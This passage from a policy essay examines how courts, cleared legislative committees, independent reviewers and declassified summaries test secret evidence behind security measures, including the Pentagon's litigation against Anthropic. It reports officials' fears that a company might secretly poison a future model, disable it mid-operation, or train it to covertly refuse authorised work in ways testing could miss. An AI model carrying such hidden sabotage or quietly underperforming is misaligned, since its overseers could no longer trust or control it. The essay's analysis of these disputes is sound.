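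The Court of Justice of the European Union set a similar minimum in *ZZ* (2013). Britain had refused to readmit a man with French and Algerian nationality, who had lived there for years with his family, and had told him almost none of its reasons. The court held that officials may withhold the evidence for a decision if a judge agrees that disclosure would harm state security, but must always tell the person the essence of the grounds. In the example, officials would have to tell the company that they feared an attack on a grid, but not how they learned of the threat.

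*Kadi II*, decided a few weeks later, dealt with whether the grounds are true. The European Union had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. Kadi had received a summary of the reasons, and the court found most of them specific enough for him to answer. But it held that at least one also had to rest on a solid factual basis. Officials can keep evidence from the person and show it only to the court, but if they won't show it to the court either, the judges must decide without it. The officials lost because they had produced nothing to support the allegations against Kadi.

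Judges can also sometimes find a measure unreasonable without ruling on any secret facts. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2013, partly because the Treasury could not explain why it singled out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed. The judges had read a secret judgment from a lower court and found that it made no difference. Critics of the June order against Anthropic similarly complained that officials had restricted Fable but not a rival model on which the same bypass reportedly worked.

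### What Ralls won

American courts guarantee less. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Neither he nor the committee showed the company any evidence.

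The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. Officials had to tell Ralls what they planned to do, give it the unclassified evidence they relied on and let it respond, but they did not have to give it anything classified.

The difference between *Ralls* and *AF* matters most when the unclassified file contains little. A British court would require officials to disclose the gist of the secret allegations or refuse to uphold the order. Under *Ralls*, officials could hand over some maps and company records but keep secret the allegation that persuaded them. Still, the unclassified file can contain mistakes that the company is best placed to correct, and officials can no longer withhold unclassified documents because another document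 is classified.

### The TikTok case

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Members had received a classified briefing before they voted. When TikTok sued, the government filed statements from intelligence and FBI officials with passages blacked out, and gave the full versions only to the judges. TikTok objected to the use of evidence it could not answer.

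The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 without relying on the secret passages. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it as well and wrote that its analysis used only the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad of this, because secret evidence in court raised "obvious constitutional concerns". He left open whether Congress or the courts could design a fair way to use it.

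The public record in the TikTok case was fairly extensive. TikTok had about 170 million American users and collected a great deal of data about them, sometimes including their contacts. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. Officials had negotiated with TikTok for years over safeguards and had explained publicly why they did not think they could monitor compliance. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court relied on the risk to users' data and held that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction, without waiting for China to exploit the data.

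This makes the case a good precedent for public justification, though not a very demanding one. Anyone could read the reasons and argue that the prediction was too speculative. But the judges did not have to decide what to do when the public record is too weak and the secret one might be strong. They also could not test how urgent the threat was. President Trump postponed enforcement several times in 2025, although Congress had treated the app as dangerous enough to ban.

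A government that tried to stop researchers from publishing would probably face a stricter test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that classifying private AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They expect a licensing scheme for AI models to face much less trouble.

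Even under the stricter test, secret evidence can persuade a judge. In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge read secret statements from officials and blocked publication. The magazine's lawyers who had security clearances could read the secret filings but could not discuss them with their clients. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

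### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The main AI litigation so far is about the Pentagon's March 2026 decision to label Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a separate matter from the June export order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the label the same day and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon issued formal designations on 3 March under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

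The stated evidence was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote it one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not get the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

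Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Once the company could read this, it replied that it cannot access models running on the military's systems, and that the department tests each new version before using it. On 17 March Michael repeated the claim in a sworn statement. His next one, a week later, covered only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, and that its behaviour in the dispute had made it impossible to trust.

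Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had failed to give it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the law covered covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The department pointed out that the statute sometimes lets it limit disclosure. Lin answered that the department had offered no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from giving notice, and had put its entire record on the court's public docket. Officials had therefore withheld their reasons from the company when there was apparently no need for secrecy.

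The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk, and reports that the department's stated reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude so that it failed to do work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that Hegseth was legally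 obliged to look for less intrusive measures, and that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Secret evidence does not seem to explain why the courts disagreed. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows no classified filing up to late August. The courts applied different laws, and the judges differed in how willing they were to accept a prediction. Katsas's worry has some basis, because a company that openly objects to certain uses could train a model to refuse them, and testing might miss it. That is a reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does much less to explain why officials gave the company no chance to reply before acting.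 Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios'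 *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude under the surviving designation.

### Do judges defer too much?

Sceptics argue that judicial review is not a real check because judges are too reluctant to overrule officials on security. Judges know less about threats than intelligence agencies do, and a judge who wrongly lifts a restriction may be blamed for an attack, whereas few people will notice an unnecessary restriction. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, a comparison that will rarely favour the company.

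Winning in court may not change much. The D.C. Circuit has found that officials denied a fair procedure to two Iranian opposition groups labelled as terrorists. In August 2026, it found the same for Hesai, a technology company labelled a Chinese military company. Each time, the court told officials to reconsider but left the label in place. Ralls received some unclassified evidence after it won, then settled with the government in 2015 and sold the wind farms.

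Defenders of judicial review reply that it affects officials long before a judge rules. Deeks, who argued that secret reasons are better than none, has called this an "observer effect", in which officials change a security policy because they expect a court to examine it. The TikTok litigation fits this description, since officials who knew that judges might refuse to use the classified passages had good reason to make the public case as strong as possible.

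The Anthropic litigation partly supports the reply. It made Michael's memorandum public, and the government abandoned the memorandum's central claim when challenged. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers also told the court contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military, despite Hegseth's announcement. Other companies could then plan around a much narrower ban. None of this required the judges to know more about national security than the Pentagon.

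But Hegseth had announced his decision before anyone wrote the memorandum, so the prospect of review seems to have led officials to document the decision rather than think it through. Officials may also respond to review by choosing powers that courts can barely examine. In June, less than three months after Lin first blocked the Pentagon's measures, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under a statute that exempts it from most challenges to its reasoning. Its letter gave almost no reasons. There is no evidence that it chose the statute to avoid review, and it had its own concerns about the models. Still, officials disclosed much more in the Pentagon dispute, where a judge could demand their reasons.

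The sceptics are probably right that judges will seldom reject a threat assessment that has some evidence behind it. Judges are better at catching officials who skip a required step, change their story or treat similar companies differently. These are common faults in bad decisions, and a judge can often find them in the unclassified part of the file.

### A fair hearing for one company

The procedures for secret evidence protect the person or company in the case. If the company in the grid example received the gist in a closed hearing, had a good advocate and lost, it would have been treated fairly. But its several million users would know only that a judge had agreed with the officials. In Britain, they might not be able to read the whole judgment, because judges put the parts that discuss secret evidence in a separate, closed judgment.

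The company's interests may also differ from its users'. It could accept a confidential settlement that restored its largest contracts and left the model unavailable to everyone else. The users could try to sue, as a group of TikTok's creators did when they argued that the law violated their own freedom of speech. But a customer who has only lost a useful product will often have no right to be notified or to see the evidence, and foreign customers with no connection to the United States generally have no due process rights there.

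## Can cleared legislators or independent reviewers check the evidence for the public?

Users of the suspended model may have no right to a hearing, but some of their elected representatives can see secret evidence. A *cleared committee* is a group of legislators allowed to see classified evidence on behalf of the whole legislature. In the grid example, officials would show the committee the intercept and the transcript in private, and its members would tell everyone else whether the evidence justified the suspension.

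Citizens who accept cleared legislators' judgment of the secret evidence are relying on them to have read it, understood it and felt free to call it weak. That is a lot to assume, because legislators are busy, few of them are engineers, and secrecy rules may stop them from consulting one.

### How the committees work in three countries

Until the 1970s, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. After press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. Britain set up its Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) in 1994 and gave it wider powers under the Justice and Security Act 2013. Canada set up its National Security and Intelligence Committee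 of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) in 2017.

| | US intelligence committees | Britain's ISC | Canada's NSICOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Party leaders in each chamber | Parliament votes on the Prime Minister's nominees | The government, on the Prime Minister's recommendation |
| What they can demand | Officials must keep them informed, and they can issue subpoenas | Agencies must supply what it asks for unless a minister vetoes it | Departments must supply what it asks for, with listed exceptions and a ministerial power to refuse |
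| Current operations | Officials must report covert actions, usually in advance | Usually off limits unless the Prime Minister agrees | A minister can block a review that would harm national security |
| Staff | Several dozen, with clearances | A small secretariat | A small secretariat |
| Who controls publication | The committee or the chamber can vote to publish over the President's objection | The Prime Minister can remove passages | The Prime Minister can order the committee to remove passages |

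The British committee's oversight of current operations is limited, so if the intercept came from an informant who was still inside the foreign group, the committee might not see it until long after the AI suspension had ended.

American intelligence committees have the strongest power to publish secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the Senate's procedure. If the Senate committee votes that releasing a secret would serve the public interest, it consults the party leaders and notifies the President. The President then has five days to object in writing and explain why national security should outweigh that interest. If he objects, the full Senate considers the dispute in closed session. It can release all or part of the material, refuse, or send the question back to the committee for a final decision.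 The House has a similar procedure.

By 2014, though, the full Senate had apparently never held such a vote, according to *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on the legal blog Point of Order. The post suggests that the elaborate procedure was part of the reason. The power may still help the committee bargain with an agency, but a President has little reason to expect senators to use it.

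In Britain and Canada, the Prime Minister also controls when the committees' reports are published. The ISC sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019. He did not clear it before the general election that December, and the public could not read it until July 2020. However, Britain's ISC must say whether the Prime Minister has removed anything, and Canada's NSICOP must say how much it removed on the Prime Minister's orders and why.

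### Briefings for eight people, or four

The President can keep the most sensitive covert actions from most members of the congressional intelligence committees. A 1980 law allows officials to brief only the "Gang of Eight", meaning the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior Republican and Democrat on each committee. The idea arose after President Carter launched a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees in advance. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future Presidents could tell a few members "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

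The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that the President must give written reasons for limiting a briefing to eight members of Congress. After 180 days, he must either inform the rest of the committee members or tell them why he still can't. The eight cannot veto a covert action. They can object privately or try to stop Congress from refilling the CIA's contingency fund, but trying to block the money would mean telling colleagues why. Critics complain that members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with the rest of the committee.

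Officials have sometimes briefed even fewer legislators. When the Bush administration first disclosed its warrantless surveillance programme to Congress, it informed only the "Gang of Four", the senior members of the two intelligence committees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. No statute provides for Gang of Four briefings.

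Senator Jay Rockefeller became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in January 2003, but his staff said that nobody briefed him on the programme until 17 July (UPI, 2005). That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (Media Matters, 2006). The public learned of the letter only in December 2005, when Rockefeller released it after the press had exposed the programme.

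Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Cheney later said that everyone in the crucial meetings had "signed up" to the programme and nobody had objected, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*. Shrader reported for the Associated Press that some Democrats denied having approved anything.

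Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have done more, for instance by taking his doubts to the President or trying to block the money. But Rockefeller's complaint was that he couldn't tell whether he should object. He needed a lawyer to say whether the programme was legal and an engineer to say whether it worked as officials described. Cheney's answer shows that officials can later count a briefed member's silence as consent.

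### How many senators read the Iraq estimate?

Every senator, and any aide with a clearance, could read the 92-page National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq before the October 2002 vote on whether to authorise war. The estimate later proved badly wrong.

Few senators read the full National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq, although the exact number is unknown. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six had read beyond the five-page summary, citing congressional aides responsible for guarding the document. The Hill surveyed senators in 2007 for *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, and 22 said they had read all of it. The offices of another 38 said that the senator had not read it all or could not remember. A former senior intelligence staffer told the newspaper that the true number was certainly below ten.

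These figures can't all be right. Eight of the nine Democrats on the Intelligence Committee recalled reading the estimate, and they alone would exceed the Post's total. Some senators may have misremembered or been unwilling to admit in 2007 that they had voted on a war without reading the evidence. The aides may also have missed some readers. A spokeswoman for Rockefeller, by then the committee's chairman, said it had no record of who had read the document, so it could not settle the matter. Even 22 readers would be less than a quarter of the Senate.

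Senators gave ordinary reasons for not reading the full document. Ben Nelson said everybody gets summaries. John Kerry had read the summary and said he got the rest "straight" from senior officials in personal briefings. Those officials worked for the administration that wanted the war, so the people arguing for the war were also telling legislators what the evidence contained.

Senators who read the whole document still disagreed. Patrick Leahy said it was enough to make him vote against the war, whereas Roberts came away believing that Iraq had the weapons. Both reactions would have been useful to voters at the time, if they had also known that most of the other senators were relying on what others had told them.

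### The TikTok briefing

Legislators moved much faster on TikTok. On 7 March 2024, the House Energy and Commerce Committee met to consider the bill that became the TikTok law. House rules normally require a week's notice of a hearing, but the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said that she and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, had agreed to waive this after a classified briefing the week before. Within 16 minutes of the start, members had voted 43 to 0 to continue in secret, according to the committee's hearing record, *Legislation to Protect American Data and National Security from Foreign Adversaries* (2024).

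A staff memo from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) listed officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the expected witnesses. Staff needed a high-level clearance to attend. Roll Call's *House panel votes for TikTok divestiture, curtailed data brokering* (2024) reported that the committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0 later on the day of the hearing, about 48 hours after its sponsors introduced it. Pallone had complained in the open part of the hearing that the process was rushed and that Democrats needed more time to study a bill with complex constitutional problems.

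Some committee members would probably have voted the same way without any briefing. The committee had questioned TikTok's chief executive in public a year earlier, many members already distrusted the company, and the White House had worked with the bill's sponsors and promised that President Biden would sign it. Because the vote does not show how many members the briefing swayed, it does not establish that the secret evidence was overwhelming.

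Senators had their own briefing on 20 March. Afterward, Richard Blumenthal called TikTok "a gun aimed at Americans' heads". He would not describe the evidence but said all of it should be public, according to Michigan Public's *Senators push to declassify TikTok intel and hold a public hearing* (2024). Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, wanted to declassify part of the analysis, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted a public hearing. Tom Cotton agreed officials could release some of the evidence but thought that what people already knew was enough to show the threat.

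The next day Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Marsha Blackburn asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify information about TikTok. They wrote that this would "better educate the public on the need for urgent action" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2024). They asked for openness because they expected the evidence to help their case, which makes it less likely that they were bluffing. But a release designed to win support for their case might well leave out evidence that weakened it.

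Some of what the House committee heard became public because TikTok sued. Rodgers (2024) told members that July, in *Chair Rodgers Opening Statement at Full Committee Business Meeting*, that the committee had to vote before the Justice Department could have the transcript for the litigation. The government filed a redacted version in August. Phillips reports in *Here's the transcript of the secret briefing* that several pages were completely blacked out. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the law, pointed out that members and officials had repeatedly described what China might do, and that the legible parts gave no sign that China was doing it. This fits the government's concession in court that it had no specific intelligence of Chinese manipulation, although any stronger evidence would have been redacted.

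Even the judges did not receive all the testimony that members of Congress had heard. The Justice Department's *Notice of Filing Classified Transcript Ex Parte and Filing Amended Redacted Transcript* (2024) shows that the judges' classified copy of the transcript covered the Justice Department's witness but left out the secret testimony of the FBI and intelligence officials. Those agencies instead sent the judges written statements, which the department said were based on the same intelligence. The judges therefore could not check whether officials had given the committee a more alarming account than they gave the court.

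The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65, and several members who voted no had unusually good access to secret information. Himes (2024), the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said that he had more insight than most into online threats from adversaries but did not trust the government to decide what citizens may see. Jacobs (2024), in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against TikTok Ban*, wrote that she had reviewed the intelligence and did not think the bill was the answer. Castro (2024), in *Statement from Congressman Castro on House TikTok Divestiture Vote*, shared the concern about Chinese ownership but still voted no. Abigail Spanberger, a former intelligence officer who was also on the Intelligence Committee, stressed that the threat was serious.

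These short statements arguably told the public more than the unanimous committee vote did. The three opponents objected to the remedy, which any citizen could debate without a clearance, and none of them said that officials had invented the danger. If Himes had said instead that the intelligence was weak, he would have given voters a strong reason to doubt the bill without revealing any of the intelligence.

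### What the British and Canadian committees found

The ISC's findings on rendition changed after it saw more documents. In 2007 it reported no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in *extraordinary rendition*, the secret transfer of detainees to places where they faced a real risk of torture. After the 2013 Act strengthened its powers, the committee reviewed about 40,000 documents and reported in 2018 that in 28 cases the agencies had suggested or planned renditions, or agreed to ones proposed by others. The second inquiry used a wider definition, which explains part of the difference. But the earlier committee had depended much more on what the agencies chose to give it, and its members could not know what was missing.

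The committee admitted that the 2018 inquiry was incomplete as well. The government had refused to let members question officers who had been involved at the time, so the committee stopped the inquiry, published what it had, and explained why it could not finish. Such an admission is one of the most useful things a cleared committee can give the public, because it shows that the members distinguish finding nothing from not being allowed to look.

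In June 2024 Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) reported that some members of Parliament were "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign interference, but the published version left out their names. Party leaders with a clearance could read the full text, and two who did reacted differently. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she was relieved and had found no list of disloyal colleagues, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed than before. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused to seek a clearance because he thought it would stop him from speaking freely.

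The judge Marie-Josée Hogue, who led a public inquiry into foreign interference, saw the intelligence too. In January 2025 she reported no evidence of traitors in Parliament and wrote that the situation was less clear-cut than NSICOP's report had led people to fear. The committee's members had the access they needed to read the file, but they summed it up in a phrase that could describe either a paid agent or a naive politician. A statement that "the evidence supports the suspension" would also be too vague, unless the committee said exactly what the evidence showed.

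### Reviewers who are not politicians

Some governments also share secrets with independent experts. The American example is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five members when full and reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014, after the Snowden disclosures, it reported on the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority thought the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Two members disagreed and published their reasons.

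Six months later the board examined Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, which also picks up some Americans' messages. This time it concluded that the core of the programme was lawful and valuable, and it persuaded the agencies to declassify more than a hundred facts so that readers could follow its reasoning. People had good reason to take the favourable report seriously, because the same members had just condemned another programme. When the board returned to Section 702 in 2023, it split three to two over whether officials should need court approval to read what they had collected about Americans. It again published both sides.

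The board lost its three-member quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its Democratic members and left a single Republican, Beth Williams. In May a federal judge ruled that the dismissals of two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But Williams was still the only member in April 2026. The Record explained that without a quorum the board can't open or close projects, although its staff can continue work that members approved earlier.

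In April 2026 the staff published a new report on Section 702, shortly before the law was due to expire. They found that the programme still produced valuable intelligence and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats if it too rarely searched the data for information about Americans. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who called the report "a BethCLOB report". A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules the full board adopted in 2024.

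The staff may well be right about the value of Section 702, since a full and independent board reached a similar view in 2014. But readers in 2014 knew that five people from both parties had seen the evidence and any of them could have dissented. In 2026 no other member was left to disagree with Williams, and anyone who might have joined the board had seen what could happen to its members.

Britain relies on one person, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer, usually a senior barrister, who has security clearance and reports on how the terrorism laws are working. Ministers must lay the reports before Parliament. The reviewer cannot legally compel evidence and depends on the agencies, which might not cooperate with a reviewer they disliked.

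David Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) comes close to what the grid example needs. Parliament was debating whether to let the agencies keep collecting data in bulk, and the opposition wanted someone independent to check whether they needed to. Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, recruited a technical expert, a former senior investigator and a barrister who had worked as a special advocate. They questioned officials and studied about 60 secret cases, including whether the agencies could have got the same results by other means. Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the four powers. For the fourth, hacking many devices at once, he found a distinct but not yet proven case.

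He published summaries of many of the cases, so readers could see what kind of evidence had persuaded him. The government had asked him only whether the powers were useful. Parliament had to decide whether they were worth the loss of privacy, and its members could debate that in public.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

A lawyer with a security clearance still could not judge whether a jailbreak gives an attacker much help. Most people who can judge this work at AI companies or at the small organisations that test their models. In late 2026, two companies gave some of these testers access.

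In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, would have access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

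OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat better for the public, because a company can withhold less under "narrow" redactions than under "confidential information", which could cover most of what happens inside it. OpenAI has given access to more organisations, so one may catch what another misses. A request for delay can also do harm. The export controls on Fable and Mythos lasted only 18 days, so a report that arrived a month late would have missed the whole dispute.

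METR works inside these companies at their invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. An evaluator who wants to stay has some reason to be tactful, although METR would also lose much of its value to the companies if people thought it was hiding things for them. Published redactions would help, particularly if evaluators could say when they thought a deletion had changed the meaning of a report.

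Evaluators with this kind of access could have helped settle the argument over Fable in June by repeating Anthropic's comparison with other models and publishing the result without the prompts. But they would have learned nothing about any intelligence the government had. In the grid example, they could check the transcript but not the intercept. A cleared committee could read the intercept but would struggle to assess the transcript.

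### What a credible verdict on an AI measure would need

Congress was poorly placed to check the order against Fable, because a month later a House committee still did not know what CAISI had found. In her Just Security essay, Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent staff and a national security subcommittee. It would serve partly as an in-house think tank, so that members would understand concepts such as jailbreaks before a crisis. If Congress cannot agree on the broader statute she favours, she wants it at least to require reports on how the executive uses AI for national security, like those it already receives on offensive cyber operations.

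Expert staff would have helped Rockefeller only if officials had let them attend the briefing. A committee that wants to say "we have seen it and it supports the measure" therefore needs a right to bring its own cleared lawyer and engineer to every briefing. Two or three more named readers add little risk when the evidence has already passed through several agencies, though officials may object that each one could leak it. To check the transcript, the committee also needs someone who can rerun the test. It could give clearances to a few outside evaluators and require the company to let them use the suspended model.

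Testing the model would also partly address Sagar's worry about overseers who see only what officials show them. The committee should also be able to question the company separately. The agency's head should certify in writing that the file includes any dissenting assessments, because a false certificate would be easier to punish than a selective briefing. If officials hold something back, the committee should say so publicly, as the ISC did in 2018.

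Legislators suit this job better than a board in one respect, because a President cannot dismiss them. But they have party loyalties, and those in the President's party may not want to embarrass him. Equal numbers from each party would help, as would letting either side demand documents. If members of both parties then agree, outsiders can reasonably give that some weight, although the vote to authorize the Iraq war showed that both parties can be wrong.

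The committee should publish how many members read the whole file, not how many had access to it. It should also answer specific questions, as Anderson did. Did this model complete an attack that other available models could not? Did the intelligence show a particular group planning to use the model, or only a general interest in hacking? Would a narrower measure have worked? Members may reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the last, and a bare statement of support would not show this.

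Officials could still delete details that would expose a source or help an attacker, with each deletion marked and explained. They should not be able to delete the committee's answers, the vote or the fact that somebody dissented, and they should have to finish by a fixed date. Without that deadline, a Prime Minister or President could delay the committee's report, as Johnson did with the one on Russia.

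Dissenters need to be able to explain their reasons. In the grid example, two members might write that the intercept was genuine but that the transcript came from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. This would show the company's engineers exactly what to dispute without revealing the source or the prompts. However, a member might oppose the measure for partisan reasons and hint at doubts that the file doesn't support, and the majority could not fully reply without disclosing secrets. Requiring dissenters to say which of the committee's specific answers they reject would limit this problem, because their cleared colleagues could then say whether anything in the file supported the objection.

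## Do declassified summaries inform the public or mislead it?

A cleared committee can say whether secret evidence supports a measure, but citizens learn little about the evidence. They learn more from a *declassified summary*, a public version of a secret assessment with the protected details removed. But a summary can mislead them, because they cannot compare it with the original and may trust it more than an ordinary government statement.

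The United States and Britain published declassified intelligence summaries before two wars. In 2002 they described chemical and biological weapons in Iraq that invading troops never found in significant quantities. In the months before February 2022 they warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and it did.

### How officials turn a secret assessment into a public one

Officials usually start from a finished assessment, in which analysts have already drawn conclusions from intercepts, photographs and informants' reports, and remove anything that would reveal a source. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, skipped this step and quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, recount that the Soviets changed their codes and for two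 decades Britain could read far fewer of their most sensitive diplomatic messages.

A summary therefore has to describe how good the evidence is without showing it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American intelligence agencies, distinguishes likelihood from confidence. *Likelihood* is the chance that something is true or will happen, and each term for it has a range. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. *Confidence* is how good the analysts think their basis for a judgement is, given their sources and their understanding of the subject. Someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that it has an even chance of landing heads, while someone who has only heard about it might give the same odds with low confidence. Analysts may not put a confidence level and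 a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Under the rules, analysts should also describe the quality of their sources, separate what they know from what they assume, and consider other explanations. They should report significant disagreements between agencies and say what new information would change their minds. But the rules are for writing assessments, which mostly go to officials, and they include no guidance on how to keep these features in a public version.

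Finally, the agencies that collected the intelligence clear the summary after checking that it does not expose a source or a technique. This check can easily miss a misleading summary, because officials are looking for leaks and a missing caveat does not leak anything. Someone also has to compare the summary with the classified version and ask whether readers of each would believe the same thing.

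### The American white paper of October 2002

In October 2002 Congress was about to vote on war with Iraq. The intelligence agencies had just finished a secret estimate of the country's weapons programmes, the one that few senators read in full. Three days later the Director of Central Intelligence published a white paper that served as its public version. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the main conclusions of the two documents. They were nearly identical in layout, but differed in places like these ("WMD" means weapons of mass destruction):

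| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
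| Drones | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with a dissent from the Air Force | The same purpose, according to "most analysts", with no mention of the Air Force |
| Ways to deliver biological weapons | Bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

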